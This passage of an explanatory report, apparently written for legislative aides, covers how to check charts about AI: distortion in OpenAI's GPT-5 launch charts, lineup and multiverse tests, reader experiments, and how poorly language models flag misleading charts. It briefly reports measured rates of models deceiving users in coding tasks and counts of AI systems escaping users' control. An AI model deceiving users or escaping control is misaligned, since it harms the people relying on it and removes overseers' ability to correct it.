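| o3 to GPT-5 with thinking | +8% | +143% | 17 |

A factor of zero means the chart hid a real difference, and a negative factor means it reversed the difference. On this chart, even GPT-5 without thinking seemed to beat o3 easily, though it had done worse.

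The lie factor of 17 sounds worse than it is. Lebedev (2001), in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, argues that dividing one percentage change by another exaggerates the distortion, and proposes dividing ratios instead. By that method, the fuel-economy graphic has a factor of 5.8. The GPT-5 chart has a factor of 2.2, because GPT-5's bar was 2.4 times as tall as o3's while its score was 1.08 times as high. A commenter on Tufte's site replied that Tufte invented the measure and gets to define it. The name therefore belongs to Tufte's version, but Lebedev's is more useful when the true change is small, because Tufte's grows without limit as the change in the data approaches zero.

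OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) confirms the two main scores, 74.9% and 69.1%. It also reports that OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not run reliably on its systems. Both models were tested on the same 477 problems, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The 5.8-point gap is only about as large as its margin of error, which is roughly 5.7 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise.

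The 23 problems matter more for comparisons with other companies. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% if it had failed all of them and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%. That is within GPT-5's possible range, so the chart can't show which company was ahead.

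On another slide, about how often the models deceive users in coding tasks, a label was wrong rather than a bar. The slide printed 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published the same day, gives 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3, which fits the bars. Redrawing the bars to match the labels would have made the slide worse, so an aide who spots a mismatch needs the source to tell which is wrong.

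Journalists got confused as well. Tech.co reported in *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* that the charts made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was, but the wrong label made it look worse. Since one error flattered GPT-5 and the other didn't, the errors were more likely careless than deliberate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the mistake a "mega chart screwup", and the company published corrected charts.

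The vertical axis of the AI Index's incident chart starts at zero, so the chart passes this test, but readers are still likely to misread what caused the rise.

### Picking the real chart out of a lineup

People see patterns in random data. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a test modeled on a police lineup, in which a witness has to pick the suspect from among people known to be innocent. In the lineup test, a viewer has to pick the real chart from among charts of simulated data that lack the claimed pattern. If the real chart is no different from 19 simulated ones, the viewer will pick it by luck with probability 1/20, or 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

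The test suits the claim that an AI trend has bent upward. The alternative is that growth has been steady and that the last few models happen to lie above the line. An analyst can test this as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the data on a logarithmic axis. This is the steady growth that the claim denies.
2. Estimate the noise, meaning how far measurements typically fall from the line.
3. Simulate 19 series with the same release dates, the same steady growth and random noise of that size.
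4. Draw all 20 charts in the same style, without titles or model names, and put the real one in a random position.
5. Ask someone who has never seen the real chart which panel looks most different from the others.

nullabor documentation's *The line-up protocol* describes a free function for the R statistics language that hides the real chart in a random position, among 20 panels by default. The analyst still has to supply a realistic simulation, and the noise is the difficult part. If it's too small, the simulated lines come out smooth and the real one stands out because it is jagged. If it's too large, it will hide a real bend.

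METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Suppose time horizons double exactly every six months, a new model appears every three months, and each measurement has an independent error of that size. A line fitted to six consecutive models will show a doubling time between 4 and 11 months in 95% of cases. We can also split twelve models into an earlier and a later six and compare their trends. In about 15% of such series, growth will seem to speed up by at least as much as a change from doubling every seven months to every five, even though the true doubling time is constant.

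A more careful simulation would resample the tasks and refit every model's horizon, as METR does for its intervals. Every model takes the same tasks, so METR's errors are partly correlated, and adding independent errors to the finished dots would miss that correlation.

Several viewers make the test stronger. If *k* of *K* people pick the real chart, the p-value is the probability that at least *k* would do so by luck, each with a chance of 1/20. If two of five colleagues pick it, that probability is 2.3%. Buja and colleagues print this formula with the inequality reversed, giving the chance of *k* or fewer, and gunnhildsp (2021) repeats the error in *Graphical inference*. The printed version gives 99.9% for the same result.

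The formula also assumes that every simulated panel is equally eye-catching. If all five colleagues see the same 20 panels and one simulated panel has an extreme outlier, that panel may attract most of the votes. Graphics Group @ ISU's *Inference for Lineups* (2020) describes a calculation that allows for this. Generating a new set of 19 simulated panels for each person is a simpler precaution.

Viewers have to be new to the data. Buja and colleagues let analysts test themselves once, if a program hides the real chart's position from them, but not a second time, because they will remember the chart's quirks. Staff who have followed AI news will recognize METR's chart, so a colleague who works on highways would be a better viewer.

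The same paper proposes a warm-up, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which people look at simulated charts to learn how much structure chance can produce. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) recommends it for calibrating one's eye. A legislative aide could learn a lot from ten minutes of this. In gunnhildsp's example, made from shuffled Norwegian temperature records, one panel seems to show a rise at the start of the period and another a rise at the end. A late rise like that, though produced by chance, could easily be presented on a slide as evidence that AI is accelerating.

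If readers can't pick the real chart out of a lineup, the pattern may still exist. Buja and colleagues hid the daily returns of the bank HSBC among seven shuffled versions. They expected readers to struggle with the 259 trading days of 2005, a calm year. With 2,087 days from 1998 to 2005, the real series stands out because volatility jumped after Russia's 1998 default and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most AI trends have few points, so a lineup will often miss a bend that exists. When readers can't pick the real chart, an aide should report that the data aren't enough to distinguish steady growth from faster growth.

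### Rerunning every defensible choice

A lineup tests whether a pattern could be due to chance, but the pattern may also depend on how the analyst prepared the data. A multiverse analysis reruns the analysis with every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. For a trend in time horizons, an analyst might consider three starting years, two success rates, two sets of tasks, and two ways to treat people's failed attempts, counting or discarding them. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 doubling times, and a chart of all 24 shows how much the headline figure depends on the analyst's choices.

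Some choices in making a chart have no right answer. In a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the research group Epoch AI calls using a single measure of progress across several benchmarks a "difficult and subjective exercise". It chose gains in percentage points for simplicity and says this measure is imperfect in some ranges. Someone else could reasonably have used the fall in the error rate, which would show a rise from 90% to 95% as a halving of errors rather than a five-point gain.

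In the invented benchmark headlined "AI has overtaken humans", for example, Model F averaged 71% and the volunteers 66% across four equally weighted types of task. An analyst might reasonably give one type double weight because it matters more to the agency concerned.

| Type with double weight | Model F | Volunteers | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | Model |
| Coding | 74.8 | 64.0 | Model |
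| Mathematics | 72.8 | 62.4 | Model |
| Documents | 71.2 | 68.8 | Model |
| Planning | 65.2 | 68.8 | Volunteers |

The model's lead in four of the five rows doesn't make the headline 80% likely to be true, because the rows overlap heavily and someone chose which ones to include. The last row is the useful one because it shows officials that the headline depends on how much planning matters in the job at hand.

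For the incident chart, the choice that matters most is who does the counting.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, cases | 233 (2024) | 362 (2025) | 1.55 times |
| *AI Hacking Incidents*, reported attacks | 27 (2024) | 80 (2025) | 3.0 times |
| McKinsey survey, organizations with any incident | 8% (2024) | 8% (2025) | None |

The second row comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI. By November 17, it included 177 attacks for 2026. According to the list, that total omits unreported attacks. Of the 289 attacks listed since 2023, 146 are graded as confirmed, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

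Other counts differ even more. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in several languages, averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026, according to the AI Index. At that rate, it would collect about 3,900 a year, eleven times the AI Incident Database's figure for 2025. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that puts incidents involving AI agents in the tens of thousands, most with no known real-world harm.

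These sources measure different things, so comparing them is a looser multiverse analysis than the table of weights. Every count of reports that covers more than one year rises, and the AI Index notes that the OECD's monthly series also rises sharply. An official can therefore trust that reported cases are increasing. But the rate of growth depends on which list is used, and the share of surveyed firms with an incident didn't grow.

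### What the checks can't catch

Redrawing, lineups and multiverse analyses all need the data. METR's task results and the AI Incident Database are public, but companies often show a slide without releasing the numbers behind it. Even a published analysis can leave out its best evidence, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show. Without the data, an aide can still do the first three steps and ask the publisher for the numbers, or ask an outside group with access to run the tests. If the publisher refuses, the office can treat the chart as an assertion, though the refusal doesn't show that the chart is wrong.

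People look harder for flaws in charts they dislike, so an office could run these steps on every chart it plans to use in a speech.

The more serious limit is that a chart can pass every test and still measure the wrong thing. The incident chart has an undistorted axis, a rise too large for chance, and growth that other lists of reports confirm, but it counts reports rather than incidents. None of the tests would reveal this, and an aide would learn it only in the second step, by reading how the database's editors work.

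Better reporting would at first make incident counts harder to interpret. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that tracks AI systems escaping their users' control, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. If a legislature required that, the count would jump in the first year even if the systems behaved as before, and someone would present the jump in a chart.

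## How to test what readers conclude, and what software can catch

An aide can measure a chart's bars, redraw its axes and check whether its trend could be due to chance without asking any readers. But even an accurate chart can lead readers to conclusions its data don't support, and to find out how often that happens, someone has to show people the chart and read what they write about it.

### Accurate charts, unsupported conclusions

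*Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19. It looked for design violations, such as a truncated axis or two vertical axes with different scales, and for reasoning errors, such as picking one convenient country or treating a coincidence in timing as a cause.

Of the 1,539 posts that used a chart to argue for an opinion, 84% contained a reasoning error. Design violations were about as common in posts with reasoning errors (11%) as in the rest (13%). The writer had misread the chart in only 10 posts.

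Most of the charts in opinion posts (58%) were screenshots from reputable sources. One came from a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, where most of the infected people were vaccinated. Someone posted it as evidence that vaccinated people were "super-spreaders". But a large share of the population was vaccinated. In a town of 1,000 where 90% are vaccinated, if 5% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated fall ill, there will be 45 vaccinated cases and 20 unvaccinated ones, although vaccination cuts the risk by three-quarters. The CDC warned in the report's text against drawing conclusions about vaccines from these data, but the screenshot showed only the chart.

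A chart of AI incidents by company could mislead in the same way if one company had far more users than the others.

Earlier researchers found far more design violations, probably because they collected charts that people had already called misleading. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022) draws on 1,143 such charts. Lisnic and colleagues counted visual flaws in 57% of them and found that only 7% were accurate charts with a misleading message. Software developers have since built and tested detectors on charts from that collection.

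Lisnic's team judged posts by what the writer said, so their results show how people argue with charts, not what readers came to believe. In a simpler first attempt, four people rated how deceptive 400 posts were. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.35 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The usual minimum is 0.667. The raters noticed different features, and their own beliefs about the pandemic affected their answers. An office that asks a few colleagues whether a chart is misleading should expect the same problems.

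### A test with two versions of a chart

It is easier to agree on whether a particular sentence goes beyond the data. Suppose an office wants to know if the title "AI can now do a week's work" above METR's time-horizon chart causes more overreach than a longer title that mentions software tasks and the 50% success rate. It could run the following test:

1. Before anyone sees the charts, write down the claims that the data support and the likely claims that they don't.
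2. Assign each reader to one version at random, so that the two groups start with similar beliefs about AI on average.
3. Take the chart away and ask for its main message in a sentence or two. Ask this before any multiple-choice question, because the options would suggest answers.
4. Shuffle the answers, and have two people who don't know which version each reader saw code them separately against the list.
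5. Compare the share of overreaching answers in the two groups.

The answer "AI finishes week-long programming tasks about half the time" stays close to the data, while "AI can replace an employee for a week" overreaches in scope and certainty. The coders should also note whether an answer contains the main point the data support. Otherwise, a confusing chart may look like an improvement because readers who write only "something about AI" don't overreach much.

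The number of readers depends on the difference the office wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of overreach for the two versions and *p̄* is their average, each version needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

readers. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For rates of 40% and 60%, the bracket is 1.386 + 0.583 = 1.969. Its square divided by 0.04 is 96.9, so the test needs 97 readers per version.

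| Rates of overreach to tell apart | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 32% and 68% | 30 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |

With 97 readers per title, the test detects a difference more reliably than it measures its size. If 58 readers overreach with one title and 39 with the other, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 33.

Careless coding weakens the test. If coders misjudge one answer in ten, in both directions, true rates of 40% and 60% will look like 42% and 58%, and the test will need 153 readers per version instead of 97. Some readers also won't pay attention. In an error-bar experiment described below, about a quarter of the participants failed a simple check. At that rate, the office would need to recruit 131 people per version to end up with 97.

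### Recruiting legislative staff

A briefing for legislative staff should be tested on committee and personal aides from both parties, including some from legislatures that have no policy analysts. Comparing two versions takes 194 readers, who would be hard to recruit by email. At the reply rate of the survey on AI policy (129 of 7,355 offices), recruiting them would mean contacting about 11,000 offices, more than that survey had on its list. At the 6.8% rate of the food-desert survey, about 2,900 invitations would be enough. Running the test at a training session for new staff would probably be easier.

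Aides in the same office talk to each other, so the organizer should assign whole offices to a version. Because colleagues also tend to think alike, this requires more readers. With five aides per office and a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, each version needs 136 readers, 1.4 times as many as if aides were assigned individually.

A paid online panel is still useful for a pilot because it will cheaply reveal confusing labels and common misreadings before the organizer uses up the few available aides. But it can't replace the aides, as an experiment with climate forecasts showed. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues gave policymakers forecasts of warming by 2100 in one of three formats, similar to those in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs. They revised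 those beliefs more when the figure showed each climate model's estimate as well as the overall range.

The researchers repeated the experiment with European business students. The students' prior beliefs were similar, but they followed the forecasts more closely, and the format made no difference to them.

### Showing uncertainty

The most common advice for preventing overstated certainty is to show how uncertain a number is. Communicators often worry that this will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some people read only an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

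| Change in trust compared with no mention of uncertainty, in standard deviations | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Showing uncertainty as a range reduced readers' trust only a little, while describing it in a sentence reduced trust more. People's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they responded to uncertainty in migration figures. In a further experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they showed no detectable loss of trust in the number or the statisticians.

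Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, since an uncertain estimate deserves less weight. But people didn't adjust their trust to the amount of uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people found the figure about equally uncertain. The word "estimated" didn't convey any uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville's workshop participants also gave too little weight to intervals, so a briefing on Claude Opus 4.5 could state explicitly that METR's data fit both a two-hour and a twenty-hour model.

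Error bars can also lead readers to conclude more than the data support. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) told 2,351 online workers that they were in a contest to slide boulders over ice. The workers could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would beat a standard one only 57% of the time.

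Some participants saw confidence intervals, which show how precisely the researchers know each average. These were based on 1,000 slides, so the bars were short and far apart. Others saw prediction intervals, which show how much single slides vary, and these bars were long and overlapped almost completely. People who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. Medical professionals, data scientists and professors also made sizable overestimates in later experiments, so training offers limited protection.

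Readers could make the same mistake with METR's chart. If METR added thousands of similar tasks, its error bars would shrink, but a manager could not predict any better whether the model will finish a particular job. A strip of small marks showing which tasks of a given length the model solved and which it failed would help the manager more.

Prediction intervals have a drawback too. Hofman's team point out that, without the number of participants, these intervals make it hard to see whether a difference between averages is real, so the team showed their own results both ways. A chart should emphasize how much outcomes vary if it informs a decision about one job, and how well testers know the averages if it compares two models.

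Making the average too prominent may undo the benefit of either display. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) compared eight ways of showing uncertainty. They warn that when a design emphasizes averages, readers may overlook the uncertainty and judge an effect by the distance between the averages.

### Notes and warnings

Adding a note under a chart takes less work than making a new chart, but it corrects only part of the error. In the boulder experiment, Hofman and colleagues also asked people how much of the game's currency they would pay for the special boulder. Someone who maximized expected winnings would have paid 17.5.

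| What participants saw | Caption matched the chart | Caption described both intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 80 | 72 |
| Prediction intervals | 50 | 54 |

The fuller caption closed two-fifths of the gap between the groups, less than changing the chart did. Redrawing the confidence intervals on the other chart's longer axis also helped only somewhat.

People who want a chart to support their view can also ignore its notes. One post that Lisnic and colleagues collected compared COVID-19 cases in Iceland, where most people were vaccinated, with cases in Nigeria, where few were, and implied that vaccines didn't work. The chart carried a note about limited testing, and Iceland was doing over 200 times as many tests per person as Nigeria.

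Lisnic, Lex and Kogan (2024), in *'Yeah, this graph doesn't show that'*, found that misleading chart posts about COVID-19 drew more replies pointing out fallacies and caveats than accurate ones did. Officials in a closed briefing don't see such replies, so inviting a skeptic may be the nearest equivalent.

None of these results shows how a warning label on an AI chart would affect readers. The two-version test can measure this directly if the label is the only difference between the versions. The coders should count both correct and overreaching answers for each version, since a stern label could make people dismiss a sound finding.

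### Testing readers' own skill

An organization could train its readers instead of changing the chart, and test whether the training worked. Ge, Cui and Kay published a test for this in 2023 called CALVI, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations. According to *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023), each person answers questions about 15 misleading charts and 15 well-made ones. The misleading charts cover 11 ways a chart can lead people to conclusions the data don't support. The well-made ones are included because people see both kinds in daily life, and to keep test takers from assuming that every chart is misleading. A shorter version chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers.

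Researchers have given such tests mostly to online workers. *Testing the Test* (2024) tried existing tests on experts in other fields and found flaws in some of the charts and questions. A score is therefore not an exact measure of an aide's competence.

A good score on CALVI also doesn't guarantee good judgment about claims. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026), which compares several kinds of test, says CALVI asks people to identify design errors such as inverted axes and badly chosen color scales. An aide could spot every inverted axis and still accept an unsupported title above a sound chart. The paper mentions another test that covers critique and putting a chart in context, which is closer to what a legislative office needs.

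Adding a short skill test to the two-version experiment could show whether a slanted title misleads weak chart readers more than strong ones. Mini-VLAT, a test of basic chart reading, has 12 questions and takes about five minutes. But detecting a difference in the title's effect between the weaker and stronger halves of the sample requires about four times as many readers as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so the experiment would need 388 readers per version instead of 97.

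### What software catches

In an early test, Leo Yu-Ho Lo and Huamin Qu gave 150 real charts to four chatbots that can read images and asked which charts were misleading. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell as the instructions listed more types of error to look for. Only 16% of the charts were sound, so a program that called every chart misleading would have been 84% accurate.

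Tonglet's team built a larger collection, Misviz, of 2,604 real charts. About 69% contain at least one of 12 design errors. The most common error is a bar or slice whose size doesn't match its label, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch chart.

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) set a harder task. They gave 16 models 2,336 of the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic's team had labeled, along with the captions. Half of these posts were misleading. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that each team published.

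| Test and model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts flagged (false alarms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misviz, GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 84% |
| Misviz, o3 | 90% | 31% | 84% |
| COVID-19 posts, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| COVID-19 posts, Gemma 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 50% |

Gemma 3, a Google model, flagged nearly everything. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the 16 models on the posts, but it flagged two out of three sound ones.

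False alarms matter more in everyday use than in a test, because misleading charts are less common. About 24% of the original 9,958 posts were labeled as having some error. If an aide gave GPT-5.4 100 charts with that mix, it would flag about 21 of the 24 misleading ones and 51 of the 76 sound ones. Fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct, so the aide would probably soon start ignoring them.

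The labels partly explain the models' low scores. Blasilli and Angelini count a post as misleading if its chart has a design violation, even when its writer drew no bad conclusion. The published counts imply that a design violation was the only fault in about 46% of the posts labeled misleading in the original collection. Lisnic's team had declined to call such posts misleading. People also disagree about these judgments, so no model could score close to 100%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and they may do better.

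Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on Misviz. In 14 cases the model had misapplied a definition, for instance by reporting two vertical axes on a chart that only had two lines. In 10 cases it had misjudged the size of a bar or slice, so measuring with a ruler is more reliable for a chart like OpenAI's. Even when a model correctly classifies a chart as misleading, it often gives the wrong reason. The stronger of the two models, o3, identified exactly the right set of errors in 59% of the misleading charts.

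A linter, a program that applies fixed rules to a chart's axes, gives fewer false alarms. On computer-generated charts with known axis values, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, though it caught only about half of the misleading charts. On real images, where another program first had to read the axes, it caught a fifth. It therefore suits an office checking its own charts before publication. For charts from elsewhere, Das and Mueller's *MisVisFix* (2025) describes a dashboard in which language models look for 74 kinds of problem and propose corrections. A person still has to decide whether each warning is right.

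### One image, two claims

Tonglet's team left out errors that mislead only when paired with a particular claim, and they write that detecting these would require very different methods. Suppose two slides show the same accurate chart of AI incidents, one titled "Reported AI incidents rose 55%" and the other "AI became 55% more dangerous". A program that examines only the chart and not its title will classify both slides the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

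Even a program that reads the title can't reject the second one unless it knows that the database relies largely on news reports and that people used AI more in 2025, and neither fact is on the slide. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), which tests how well models answer questions about misleading charts, includes cherry-picking and defines it as showing only a subset of the data. A careful look at the chart can't reveal cherry-picking either, because the evidence is the data the designer left out.

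Blasilli and Angelini gave the models each post's caption, which may be enough to recognize when a post infers cause from timing alone. But the models wrote much the same explanations for sound posts as for misleading ones. Most of them blamed missing or selectively chosen data for almost every kind of error, while human experts blamed the way a chart was drawn when that was the problem.

GPT-5.4 flagged 92% to 94% of a different collection, the VisLies gallery of 130 notorious charts, many of which have visual distortions. The gallery contains no sound charts, so this test can't measure false alarms. A company selling a chart checker could truthfully quote that figure, and a buyer should also ask what share of sound charts the checker flags.

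An aide will probably get more from a model by giving it the chart, the exact claim and the source notes, then asking which parts of the claim the notes support. Neither Misviz nor the test on COVID-19 posts measured this. A model might also code readers' answers in the two-version test, since comparing a sentence with a written list doesn't involve reading a chart. Before relying on the model's codes, the office should have two people code 50 answers without seeing them, then check that the model agrees with the two people about as often as they agree with each other.
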